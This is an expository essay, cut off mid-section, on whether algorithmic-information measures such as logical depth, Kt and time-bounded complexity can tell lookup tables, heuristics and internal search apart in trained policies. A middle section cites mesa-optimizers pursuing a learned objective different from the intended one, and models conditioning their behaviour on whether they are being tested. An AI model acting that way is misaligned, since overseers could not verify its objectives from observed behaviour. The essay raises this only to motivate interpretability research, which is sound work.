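# Measuring whether learned policies hide expensive internal computation

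## Three ways a policy can produce good behaviour

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation a system can meet, such as a move for every chess position or a turn for every junction in a maze. Engineers now produce many policies by training a neural network until it acts well. The result is a very long list of numbers with no explanation of how the network chooses its actions. The network may have stored the answers, or it may apply simple rules of thumb that need little computation. It may also run a short procedure that works through possible plans before each action, which takes far more computation than the procedure's length suggests. Algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures an object by the programs that can produce it, has several quantities that combine a program's length with its running time. The question is whether measuring these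 quantities can distinguish the three cases in a trained network.

### Policies and the networks that compute them

The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the field in which systems learn from reward, defines a policy as a mapping from the states a system perceives to the actions it takes in them. They allow it to be a simple function, a table, or "extensive computation such as a search process". They also allow a policy to give probabilities instead of a single action. Here we can safely take the most probable action each time, so that each state has exactly one action.

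A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) describes its smallest unit, the neuron, which multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One popular function replaces every negative number with zero. Hanada shows that without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers is equivalent to a single layer. The network receives the situation at the bottom as a list of numbers, and the top layer holds one number for each possible action. A single run from bottom to top is called a forward pass. The weights stay fixed during the pass. Training sets them beforehand by repeatedly adjusting them slightly in whatever direction lowers a measure of error.

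This recipe does not determine what computation the weights end up carrying out. Hanada gives a construction for functions of one variable in which each pair of neurons marks out a narrow strip of the input range, and an output weight sets the height of the function on that strip. With enough strips, the network can match any continuous function as closely as desired. Such a network is a lookup table that stores each strip's value separately. A theorem extends the result to functions of many variables but does not specify how many neurons a particular function needs, and the number can be enormous. In deeper networks, later layers can instead combine simple results from earlier ones.

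### A table, a heuristic and a search in the same maze

Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze and must choose a direction at each junction.

A *lookup table* is a policy stored as an explicit list of situations and actions. The robot's table lists the turn to take at each junction, and the robot reads off the entry for the junction where it stands. Chess endgame tablebases are similar but much larger. They record the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, so choosing a move only requires comparing the entries for the positions one move away. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions, and the most compact version takes up 18.4 terabytes.

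A *shallow heuristic* maps features of the situation to an action in a few steps, without comparing plans. For example, the robot can follow the wall on its right, which requires knowing only whether there is an opening to the right, ahead or to the left. This rule always leads to the exit if all the maze's walls connect to the outer boundary, but a robot that starts beside a free-standing block of wall will circle it forever. The robot explores dead ends by physically walking in and out of them, and each decision takes little computation.

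An *internal search* is a computation inside the policy that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and picks one. A robot that carries a map can extend every route from its current junction one step at a time in memory, check whether any has reached the exit, and take the first turn of the first route that does. This takes more computation at each junction than using the table, and the amount grows with the size of the maze. But if someone moves a wall and corrects the map, the robot's next decision is right again, whereas the table would then contain wrong entries that the robot could not identify.

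*Reuse* separates the lookup table from the other two. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) contrasts a lookup table, which stores each output separately, with an algorithm, which stores a rule once and applies it to every input. In addition, for example, the same carry rule works for every digit position of every pair of numbers. The wall-following rule and the route search are both algorithms in this sense, since each is a short procedure that the robot applies at every junction, but they differ in how much computation each turn requires.

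Real cases may not fit neatly into one of these categories. Sutton and Barto's chess master anticipates replies and counter-replies, but also judges positions at a glance. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, point out that people seldom list candidate moves one by one. A player may look for threats that any good plan has to meet, which is a search through constraints rather than moves, and someone who looked inside the player's head for a list of moves would miss it. They conclude that nobody has a clear account of what search is. The essay *searching for searching for search* expresses doubt that looking for search is worthwhile while the concept is this unclear. That seems too pessimistic for chess at least, where "search" has a fairly definite meaning and researchers have found something that fits it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior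 of chess neural networks*, reports that the move-choosing network of the engine Leela Chess Zero processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. However, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network's later layers sometimes override the right answer.

### Program length and running time

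To compare policies by their programs one first has to fix a machine. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program at all, including programs that imitate other computers. Choose one such machine U and keep it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x },

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits. A string can be far longer than its shortest program. Jiang, Li and Vitányi, in *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method*, give the example of a tower of twos, each the exponent of the one below. Five twos in such a tower make a number with 65,537 binary digits, yet a program that prints it needs only the instruction for building towers and the number five.

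Changing the universal machine shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length. That constant can be hundreds or thousands of bits, which is enough to make a comparison between two short programs unreliable but too small to cancel a difference of millions of bits.

A policy can be written as a string by listing all situations in a fixed order and recording the action for each. K of the policy is then K of this action table. Wrapping a loop around a program that answers for one situation at a time gives a program that prints the whole table, and the loop adds only a few bits. A program that prints the table can also be converted into one that answers for a single situation, but the result can be much slower because it may have to print the table until it reaches the right entry.

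*Running time* is the number of elementary steps the machine takes before the program stops. It is separate from program length, because a ten-line program can run for a million years, while a program with a million stored answers can produce any one of them almost at once. The lookup table is long and fast, the shallow heuristic is short and fast, and the internal search is short and slow. NicholasKees and janus point out that a program much shorter than a book of chess openings could in principle find the same moves by searching through their consequences, but it would take more steps than looking them up. Strong chess engines that combine a hand-written tree search with a large learned evaluation are both long and slow.

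A short, slow program does not necessarily search. A program that computes the digits of π is short and can run for as long as one likes, but it never compares two plans. Also, each position in this picture describes a program rather than a behaviour, and many programs can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues note in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. A program that searches the whole game tree can make the same moves, so an observer who sees only the moves cannot tell which program is running.

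K alone does not help with this, because it measures the length of the shortest program and ignores how long that program runs. A 2,000-bit heuristic and a 2,000-bit search get the same score. This is why there is interest in measures that account for running time, chiefly Charles Bennett's logical depth, which measures how long the shortest or nearly shortest programs take to run, and Leonid Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of running time to program length.

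### Why anyone wants to find the search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle without running a search, but the person who designed it is. A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned model that is itself an optimizer, so the training process searches through possible networks and the finished network searches through possible actions. They add that a model which learns the output for each input separately, as a table does, can never be a mesa-optimizer, and they suspect that training may favour search because it allows a complicated policy to have a short description.

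A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, which training checks only through the resulting behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in these mazes, and they behave differently only when the doors are blue and other objects are red. The agent that seeks red things then navigates competently to the wrong place, which is worse than getting lost if the agent is powerful. More tests of behaviour may not help. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model can condition its behaviour on signals that distinguish one regime from another, such as testing from ordinary use, a finite record of its behaviour need not identify its objective. Inspecting the model's internals is another option, since finding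 the search may also reveal its objective. This argument relies on Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that search is enough structure to expect a coherent objective, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### A running example

We can try each measure on the same example. A robot stands in a patch of maze with twenty doors, each open or shut. Each of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 patterns of open and shut doors is a situation, and in each situation the robot can go north, east, south or west. Naming one of four directions takes two bits, so the full action table of any policy for this robot has 2 × 2^20 = 2^21 = 2,097,152 bits, or a quarter of a megabyte.

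Behaviour A comes from a 2,000-bit rule that takes 2^5 = 32 steps per situation. If the machine reads one door per step, it has twelve steps left after reading all twenty doors, which is enough for little more than a rule of thumb.

Behaviour B comes from a search that is also 2,000 bits long but takes 2^15 = 32,768 steps per situation. For example, it could try all 4^5 = 1,024 sequences of five moves and spend 32 steps scoring each. Assume that 2,000 bits is the shortest possible length for both A and B, and that no program of about that length produces B's actions in far fewer steps. The last assumption is strong, because people sometimes find shortcuts for real searches.

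Behaviour C is an arbitrary table with no description shorter than the table itself. It would be good only in a world without regularities, for instance one where somebody had tossed two coins for each pattern of doors to decide where the exit is.

| Behaviour | Source of the actions | Shortest program | Steps per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | rule | 2,000 bits | 2^5 |
| B | search | 2,000 bits | 2^15 |
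| C | stored table | about 2,097,152 bits | a few, to read the entry |

Most possible policies are like C, even though C may look contrived. Jiang and colleagues give the counting argument. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings that could describe them, so at least one string has no shorter description, and very few have a much shorter one. Fewer than one in a million of the robot's possible action tables can be shortened by more than 20 bits, and fewer than one in 2^2,095,000 can be shortened from two million bits to 2,000, as A's and B's can.

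B also has a second program, which reads its decisions from a table. Running the search once for each of the 1,048,576 patterns and recording the results produces this table, which is as long as C's. A robot using the table acts exactly as the searching robot does, in a handful of steps per decision.

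## Logical depth: how long the shortest descriptions take to run

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, devised logical depth, which measures the difference between behaviours A and B that Kolmogorov complexity misses. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he describes an object's *logical depth* as the plausible number of computational steps in its causal history. A fossil is deep because nobody can plausibly explain it without a long evolution. Vitányi (2019), in *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines*, gives the example of a book on number theory. Its Kolmogorov complexity is very low because its theorems all follow from a few definitions, but deriving them again would take a very long time.

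### From the shortest program to nearly shortest ones

Bennett treats each program that prints an object as a possible explanation of it, and the shortest program as the most plausible one. In a 1988 paper, he therefore tries defining depth as the running time of the shortest program, but rejects this definition as too fragile. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) quotes that paper.

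Suppose a string's shortest program is 9,995 bits long and runs for a year, while a 10,000-bit program contains the string and prints it at once. The first attempt at a definition, which equates depth with the shortest program's running time, makes the string a year deep because of a five-bit difference in length. Changing a few bits of the string, or translating both programs for another machine, may make the print program the shorter one, and the depth then drops from a year to an instant.

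Bennett's repair is to allow programs that are slightly longer than the shortest and take the fastest of them. The *logical depth of x at significance s* is

depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + s },

where time(p) is the running time of p, and s is the number of extra bits allowed. In the example, the string is a year deep at significance 4 and shallow at significance 5. Raising s admits more programs, so the depth can only fall or stay the same. Once s is large enough to admit the print program, the depth is no more than the time needed to copy the string out. A string therefore has a whole curve of depths, and a single figure means little without its s.

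Under Bennett's preferred definition, given in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), an object is *d-deep with s bits significance* if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. A compressible program contains redundant bits, which Bennett compares to ad hoc assumptions in a scientific explanation. A faster origin for the object is possible, but it would require at least s bits of such assumptions.

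The two definitions admit slightly different programs. A program within s bits of the shortest can be compressed by at most about s bits, because any much shorter description of the program would also be a description of x. But an incompressible program need not be close to the shortest. It may carry a thousand random bits that make it a thousand bits longer, and some algorithms run faster when they have random bits to draw on. Bennett also has a probabilistic version, in which the machine is fed random bits as its program. If the fraction of runs printing x that do so within t steps is below 2^−s, then x is t-deep with s bits of confidence. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, proved that an object's depth under the incompressible-program definition is also its depth under the probabilistic version, at a slightly larger s. The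 depths given below for the robot use the nearly-shortest-program definition, which is the easiest to calculate with.

### Zeros, coin tosses and endgame tables

A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A string of a million coin tosses is also shallow. It almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so a program that contains the string and prints it is close to the shortest, and that program is fast. The two strings are at opposite ends of the scale for Kolmogorov complexity, but both are at the bottom of the scale for depth, at roughly the time needed to print a million bits. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains that Bennett chooses machines that can run a print program in time proportional to the string's length, so that printing adds as little as possible to the depth.

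A deep string has a short description that takes a long time to run. The digits of π are a popular candidate. Grassberger (2012), in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, notes that they look completely random by any statistical criterion, although short programs compute them. Bennett's example is the second million digits, which a small program can print by computing π and discarding the first million. This string may therefore be deep, but nobody has proved that it is.

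Semenov and colleagues recall Leonard Adleman's 1979 example, the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1. That phrase describes the prime completely, but finding it means factoring a 41-digit number. This was hard in 1979, but an ordinary computer now does it in seconds. An estimate of depth based on the best known method is only an upper limit, and it falls whenever somebody finds a faster method.

Chess endgame tables are a more convincing example of logical depth. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that the rules of chess and of optimal play determine every entry, so the table has a short description, but generating it takes extensive computation. Here too, nobody has ruled out a short program that generates the table much faster.

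Mathematicians can prove that some infinite sequences have great depth. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) calls a sequence *strongly deep* if, for every computable time limit, the depth of all but finitely many of its initial segments exceeds the limit. It cites Bennett's theorem that the sequence recording which programs eventually stop is strongly deep. Random sequences are not strongly deep, and neither is any sequence that a program can compute, such as the digits of π. Anything a trained network does is computable, so the depth of a policy can only be a matter of degree.

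### The depth of the robot's behaviour

The robot's action table is a string of 2^21 bits, so it has a logical depth. For behaviour C, the fastest program of nearly minimal length copies out the table in about 2^21 steps. Behaviour A's rule takes 2^5 steps for each of the 2^20 situations, or 2^25 in all. Behaviour B's search takes 2^15 steps per situation, or 2^35 in all. These figures assume that no program of nearly minimal length is faster.

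| Behaviour | K | Depth | Multiple of printing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, stored table | about 2,097,152 bits | about 2^21 | 1 |
| A, rule | 2,000 bits | about 2^25 | 16 |
| B, search | 2,000 bits | about 2^35 | 16,384 |

C's 2^21 steps are only the time it takes to print the table. Any policy for this robot needs at least that many steps, and a robot with more doors would need more even if it always went north. To compare policies with different numbers of situations, one has to divide each policy's running time by its printing time, as in the last column.

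K distinguishes C from A and B, and depth distinguishes A from B. These differences appear only in the whole table. A single action is two bits long, and the machine can print two bits immediately, so every individual decision is shallow, however long the robot searched for it.

The figure for B assumes that there are no shortcuts within a search and that searches for different situations share no work. A program that prints the whole table may be able to share work. Two patterns of doors that differ in one door have most of their routes in common, so the program could evaluate those routes once and use the results for both patterns. Endgame tables depend on this kind of sharing, because their builders work backwards from finished games instead of searching afresh from every position. If B's table allowed it, its depth would be well below 2^35, even though a robot that meets one pattern at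 a time would still need 2^15 steps for its decision. Depth therefore measures the steps needed to produce all the answers together, which can be far fewer per answer than the steps needed to produce one answer alone.

Depth can also be far smaller than the work that was actually done. Bennett notes that an old rock can contain evidence of its great age and still be shallow, if a computer can simulate its uneventful history quickly. Similarly, a full search of tic-tac-toe produces moves that simple rules also give, so those moves are only as deep as the rules. A policy with low depth may therefore still use search. High depth shows that a short program for the policy must do a lot of work, but that work may not involve comparing plans.

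### The slow growth law

In the 2012 essay, Bennett states a *slow growth law*, under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. For example, a flask of sterile broth does not quickly fill with bacteria by itself. If one bacterium falls in, the flask fills within days. This is consistent with the law because one bacterium is already nearly as deep as a flask of its descendants.

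The proof for deterministic processes is short. Suppose x is shallow in Bennett's preferred sense, so that a fast program p prints it and p is compressible by at most s bits. Let q be a short, fast program that turns x into y. Running p and then q prints y quickly, since both programs are fast. The combined program has length ℓ(p) + ℓ(q) plus a constant. Because it contains p, its shortest description cannot be much shorter than p's. The combined program is therefore compressible by at most s + ℓ(q) bits, plus a constant. Thus y has a fast program with hardly more redundancy than p, so y is shallow too.

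The argument works only if q is short, since a long q could contain y. It also depends on Bennett's preferred definition, because if q discards most of x, the shortest program for y may be far shorter than the combined program, which would then not count as nearly shortest. Doty and Moser proved similar laws for two restricted kinds of depth, one for machines with a fixed finite memory and one for computations in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

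For the robot, the law implies that A's table is almost no help in producing B's. A's table takes 2^25 steps to print. If a short procedure could turn it into B's table in 2^30 steps, then B's table would have a program with little redundancy that finished in just over 2^30 steps, so the table's depth could not be 2^35. Copying B's table quickly is consistent with the law because the table being copied is already deep.

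A deep object can still consist of two shallow ones. Bennett takes a deep string x and a string r of coin tosses of the same length, and writes a third string y with a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. y on its own is as random as r, so both are shallow. But x can be recovered quickly from r and y together, so by the slow growth law the pair must be deep. If B's action table were scrambled this way, measuring either the scrambled table or the key alone would reveal no depth.

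A shallow program can produce a deep object. B's 2,000-bit search is as short as possible, so it is incompressible, and as a string it is no deeper than the results of 2,000 coin tosses. Bennett calls such objects *ambitious*, because running them starts a long calculation, although they contain no evidence that anyone has carried it out. A policy's behaviour can therefore be deep even when the code or weights that produce it are shallow.

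### What the machine and the margin change

One universal machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. Bennett therefore claims only that depth is the same on all machines up to a polynomial in the running time and a small change in s. In practice, this allows large differences. If a machine squared all running times, A's depth would rise from 2^25 to 2^50, far above B's depth of 2^35 on the original machine. B's depth would also rise, to 2^70, so the order would stay the same, but a real change of machine may not slow every program equally. Depths are therefore comparable only when they are measured on the same machine.

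A new machine also changes program lengths. Sunehag considers changing how length is measured while keeping the system that runs the computation the same. If this changes the length of the shortest description by at most c bits, the new depth at significance s lies between the old depths at s − c and s + c. A sensible s must therefore be larger than c, which can be hundreds or thousands of bits, and much smaller than the length of the string, or the print program will count as short enough. The robot's table is easily long enough to allow such an s. At s = 10,000, a program could store 5,000 of the 1,048,576 answers and so skip about half a percent of B's searches. With about a million extra bits, it could store half the answers, and B's depth would fall only from 2^35 to about 2^34. The decline is this gradual if storing answers is the best use of the extra bits, but an extra 10,000 bits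 might instead hold a better algorithm.

A slightly longer program can run much faster if the extra bits specify a better algorithm. Suppose the shortest program for Bennett's example, the second million digits of π, used the simple series π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …. It would have to add about 10^2,000,000 terms, so it could never finish. The formula π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239) takes slightly more bits to state, but needs fewer than two million terms of its series. Allowing perhaps a hundred extra bits therefore makes the calculation feasible on an ordinary computer.

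In other cases the running time falls smoothly as the program gets longer. Sunehag describes a search for the one n-bit string that a given test accepts, in which the program may receive the first few bits of the answer as a hint. Each bit of the hint halves the number of candidates. With n = 40, the search makes up to about a trillion tests without a hint, about a billion with a ten-bit hint, and one with a forty-bit hint. Another method might find the string sooner than this procedure does.

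Vitányi repairs an error in an earlier proof and shows that, among strings of length n, the largest drop in depth from one extra bit of significance grows faster than any computable function of n. This drop grows more slowly than the *Busy Beaver function*, BB(n), which is the longest running time of any program of at most n bits that eventually stops.

A counting argument makes the result plausible for the definition that allows nearly shortest programs. For each n, take the n-bit string whose shortest program runs longest. That running time outgrows every computable function. If a computable function bounded it, we could find the shortest program for any string by running all candidates up to the bound, and no algorithm can do that. Allowing roughly n bits beyond the shortest program admits a program that prints the string directly, which is fast. The depth therefore completes its fall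 in about n one-bit steps, so at least one step accounts for 1/n of the fall, and even that fraction outgrows every computable function. The robot's behaviours are much less extreme than these strings. B's depth can fall by a factor of at most 2^14, from 2^35 to the printing time.

### Sophistication

*Sophistication* is another attempt to score zeros and coin tosses low and organised objects high, but it counts bits instead of steps. The idea is to split a description of x into a part that captures its structure and a part that supplies the accidental details. For a long record of tosses of a biased coin, the first part would give the numbers of heads and tails, and the second would pick out this record among all those with the same numbers. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, define the sophistication of x at significance c as the length of the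 shortest program p such that

- p stops on every input d,
- p prints x on some input d, and
- ℓ(p) + ℓ(d) ≤ K(x) + c.

Coin tosses have almost no sophistication, since the structural part only has to say "print the input".

Antunes and colleagues proved that sophistication and logical depth are nearly the same quantity once running times are converted into program lengths. They replace a running time t with the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps before halting, which is the inverse of the Busy Beaver function. The sophistication and depth curves of a string x then agree, in both value and significance, up to terms of order log |x|, where |x| is the length of x.

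The conversion in this theorem erases the difference between A and B. A loop that counts to 2^35 needs hardly more bits than one that counts to 2^25, so the two depths are almost equal after conversion. Their sophistication is also small and almost equal, because the structural part can be a short program that runs any input for at most 2^35 steps. The 2,000-bit search is then the input, so it counts as accidental detail. Sophistication is large only for objects whose short descriptions have running times on the Busy Beaver scale, and no network runs for that long. It is also unstable, since Antunes and colleagues show that for some strings a small change in c can alter sophistication by three quarters of the string's length.

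The equivalence fails when programs can read a second string. Bédard (2020) shows this in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* using *antistochastic* strings. An antistochastic string has n bits and complexity k, and every program for it that is appreciably shorter than n bits runs for about BB(k) steps. If such a string is cut into two pieces u and v, each shorter than k bits, and programs for v can read u, then the sophistication of v is about k − |u|, while its converted depth is still about k. A program that reads u can use u's bits as well as its own to keep running, so its length no longer limits its running time.

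## Levin's Kt and complexity under a time limit

Logical depth limits the length of a program and asks how fast it can run. We can also limit the running time and ask how short the program can be. The *time-bounded complexity* of x is

K^t(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x within t steps }.

Raising t admits more programs, so K^t(x) can only fall or stay the same. It equals K(x) once the limit is long enough for the shortest program to finish. Semenov and colleagues trace the idea of limiting time to the closing remarks of Kolmogorov's 1965 paper introducing K. He wrote that he planned to study how K^t(x) depends on t, but he never published the study. Others have since studied the question. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, argue that K alone is not an adequate foundation for a theory of learning by computers.

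Leonid Levin's Kt sets no limit and charges for time instead:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }.

In K^t, t is a number of steps that we choose, while in Kt it is only part of the name. If a 100-bit program outputs x in 2^20 steps (about a million), then Kt(x) is at most 100 + 20 = 120. Any program that outputs x gives an upper bound like this, so researchers can bound Kt even for vision networks. The exact value is harder to find. *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity* (Brandt, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in linear time whether Kt(x) is below a given number.

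### Why doubling the time costs one bit

The logarithm comes from a method that Levin devised for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. If we don't know which program would find the solution, we can't run programs one after another, because some never stop. Levin's *universal search* runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length ℓ a fraction 2^−ℓ of the total time. These fractions add up to at most one if we choose a machine on which no program is the beginning of another.

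The search can run in rounds. In round k, every program of length ℓ ≤ k runs from the start for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so the round takes at most 2^k steps. A program that needs t steps finishes in the first round for which 2^(k−ℓ) ≥ t, or k ≥ ℓ + log₂ t. Therefore x first appears in round Kt(x), rounded up. Together, all the rounds up to then take less than twice as long as the last one. Fortnow notes in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity* that Levin calls this waiting time, roughly 2^Kt(x) steps, the *age* of x.

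For example, a 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in round 20, and so does a 12-bit program that needs 256. Each extra bit halves a program's share of the computing time, which doubles the wait, just as doubling its running time does. Levin, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, calls this "the big catch", because every bit a programming language wastes doubles the search time.

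*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) gives an example in which Kt captures the difficulty of a real problem. The task is to construct a prime number with n binary digits without using random choices. The fastest method the paper cites takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Its program is short, so the prime it finds has a Kt of about n/2, or roughly 100 for a prime with 200 binary digits. Conversely, if for every n some prime with n binary digits had a Kt of only n/4, universal search would find one in about 2^(n/4) steps. K does not capture this difficulty, because it is tiny for the prime that the slow method finds.

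Universal search is also as fast as any specialised solver, up to a factor that does not depend on the size of the problem. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives an upper bound of 2^ℓ on this factor for a solver of length ℓ bits. For a 2,000-bit solver, the bound is a number with 603 digits. Achille and Soatto follow Ray Solomonoff in arguing that learning helps by shortening the description of useful solvers, which reduces this factor.

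A penalty of one bit per doubling of running time is therefore right for a blind search through all programs. The speed prior, which assigns probabilities to objects, uses a similar trade-off between program length and running time. But training a network is not a blind search through programs, so there is no particular reason to apply the same penalty to trained policies.

### Ten bits between a rule and a search

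Behaviour A's rule prints the robot's whole action table in 2^25 steps, so its Kt is at most 2,000 + 25 = 2,025. Behaviour B's search takes 2^35 steps, so its Kt is at most 2,035. For behaviour C, the program that copies out the table gives a bound of about 2,097,152 + 21 = 2,097,173.

The figures for A and B are upper bounds, since another program might have a lower total. Both values are at least 2,021, because we stipulated that no program for either table is shorter than 2,000 bits, and printing 2^21 bits takes at least 2^21 steps. Placing B near the top of its range assumes that no program of about the same length is much faster.

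Even if B's value is exactly 2,035, Kt is a poor detector of expensive computation. B does 1,024 times as much work as A, but its score is only half a percent higher. A rule as fast as A's but ten bits longer would score the same as B's search. Changing the universal machine can shift the scores by hundreds of bits. A search that took 2^200 steps per situation, more than any computer could complete, would still score only 2,220. Kt separates C from the other two behaviours, but K already does that.

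### Subtracting the program length

Subtracting K removes the part of the score that doesn't depend on time. *Computational Depth* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues) proposes a family of such measures, each the difference between two complexities, and defines *basic computational depth* as K^t(x) − K(x). But *Useful Information* (Antunes, 2002) uses the same name for Kt(x) − K(x). The two quantities behave very differently on the robot's tables.

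Kt minus K is about 21 for C, 25 for A and 35 for B. We can write it as

Kt(x) − K(x) = min { (ℓ(p) − K(x)) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }.

The bracket is the number of bits by which p exceeds the shortest program. Antunes points out that it replaces the significance s in logical depth, so nobody has to choose an s. The difference is the minimum of s + log₂ depth_s(x) over s. For the robot the minimum is at s = 0, so the three values are 21, 25 and 35, the base-2 logarithms of the depths 2^21, 2^25 and 2^35.

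A and B still differ by ten bits. That is now ten out of 35 instead of 2,035, but the difference is no easier to measure, because an error of ten bits in K would cancel it. The measure also has a ceiling, since a program can always store x and print it. Antunes considers this ceiling the main drawback and recommends the measure only for running times up to about 2^n for a string of n bits. B's ceiling is about 2,095,173 bits, so it would matter only for a search of more than 2^2,095,173 steps, but the ceiling for a single two-bit action is only a few bits.

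K^t minus K can be much larger. Suppose we cap the time for printing the table at 2^30 steps. A's rule finishes well within the cap, so its K^t is 2,000 bits and the difference is zero. C's difference is also zero, because copying the table is fast. B's search takes 32 times as long as the cap allows. If the only alternative is to store the whole table, B's K^t is 2,097,152 bits and the difference is about 2,095,000 bits.

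A program can also store some of B's answers and search for the rest, which that figure does not account for. In 2^30 steps the program can complete about 1/32 of the searches, so it has to store the other 31/32 of the answers. Storing them takes about 2,032,000 bits on top of the 2,000 for the search, so the difference is at most about 2,032,000 bits.

The difference between K^t at the cap and K could be far smaller. The running example rules out fast programs of about 2,000 bits, but not fast programs of 5,000 bits. If the extra 3,000 bits held a set of good rules that reproduced B's actions in 2^27 steps, K^t at the cap would be at most 5,000 and the difference at most 3,000. Kt minus K would still be about 35, because running eight doublings faster lowers Kt by only eight bits, while the longer program adds 3,000.

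For some strings, K^t exceeds K by nearly the string's full length. There are too few programs shorter than n bits to print every n-bit string, so they must miss at least one within the time limit. Let x be the first string they miss, in alphabetical order. Then K^t(x) is at least n, but K(x) is only about log n, because this description identifies x once we know n and the limit. Semenov and colleagues use this argument for any computable time limit. Antunes and colleagues extend it to show that the number of strings with a large K^t − K grows exponentially with n, even when the limit is 2^n steps.

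With n = 2^21 and a limit of 2^30 steps, the argument shows that some action table for the robot has a gap of about two million bits, with no useful program in between. But the obvious way to find this table is to run every program shorter than 2,097,152 bits, and we would not expect a robot that used the table to leave the maze. For a useful policy such as B, we have only upper bounds on the gap. Lower bounds are difficult because, as Semenov and colleagues note, questions about time-bounded complexity soon lead to the question of whether P = NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

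### The curve of K^t against t

The numbers in the last few paragraphs depend on the chosen time limit or on a fixed weight for time. The whole curve is more informative, with the number of steps allowed on the horizontal axis and the length of the shortest program that meets that limit on the vertical axis. A base-2 logarithmic scale is convenient for the horizontal axis, since each unit then doubles the number of steps allowed.

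| Steps allowed for the whole table | A, rule | B, search | C, stored table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^21 | 2,097,000 bits | 2,097,000 bits | 2,097,000 bits |
| 2^25 | 2,000 | 2,097,000 | 2,097,000 |
| 2^30 | 2,000 | 2,034,000 | 2,097,000 |
| 2^34 | 2,000 | 1,051,000 | 2,097,000 |
| 2^35 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,097,000 |

C's curve is a horizontal line near the top of the graph. A's curve starts at the same height, falls to 2,000 bits within four doublings and stays there. B's curve stays near the top for most of its length. It has fallen by only 3 percent at 2^30 steps and by half at 2^34, and then drops to its lowest level in the last doubling.

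Every entry is an upper bound that an actual program achieves, up to a small overhead for copying and bookkeeping. C's line is also exact because we stipulated that no shorter program exists, and the 2,000-bit entries are exact too. The high entries for A and B are exact only if no program can do better than mixing computed and stored answers. If the 5,000-bit set of rules existed, B's curve would fall to 5,000 bits at 2^27 steps and then decline slowly to 2,000 at 2^35. Logical depth at a small significance and Kt − K are the same for both versions of B's curve, but the policies are very different. With the rules, 5,000 bits, far less than a trained network can usually store, can replace nearly all the work of the search.

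This curve gives all the measures so far. K is its lowest level, and K^t − K is its height above that level at a chosen time. Logical depth at significance s is the time at which the curve first comes within s bits of its lowest level. Bédard describes such pairs of functions as two ways of reading the same boundary, one along each axis. Kt is the smallest sum of the vertical coordinate, K^t, and the horizontal coordinate, log₂ t, over all points on the curve.

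Bennett's probabilistic version of depth fits the curve almost as well. Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2008) proved in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* that if K^t(x) − K(x) = b, then x has a probabilistic depth of at least t at a significance slightly above b. The difference is at most the number of bits needed to describe b or t, whichever takes fewer, plus a constant. If b is two million, describing it takes a few dozen bits.

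The curve also makes it easier to see the effect of changing the machine. With well-chosen universal machines, a computation of t steps on one takes at most about t log t steps on another, up to a constant factor. A's time could then rise from 2^25 to about 2^29.6 steps, and a constant factor of two would push it over the cap of 2^30. Measured only at that cap, A would show a gap of about a million bits, even though it is a rule of thumb. On the curve, both drops move right by about five doublings and remain about ten doublings apart.

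### The whole table or one decision

Printing the whole table is a strange task for a robot that makes one decision at a time. Fortnow explains that theorists usually measure running time against the length of the output because a program that prints a long row of zeros has only a few bits and would seem absurdly slow relative to its own length. For a policy, however, this convention lets the program share work between situations, as it does for logical depth.

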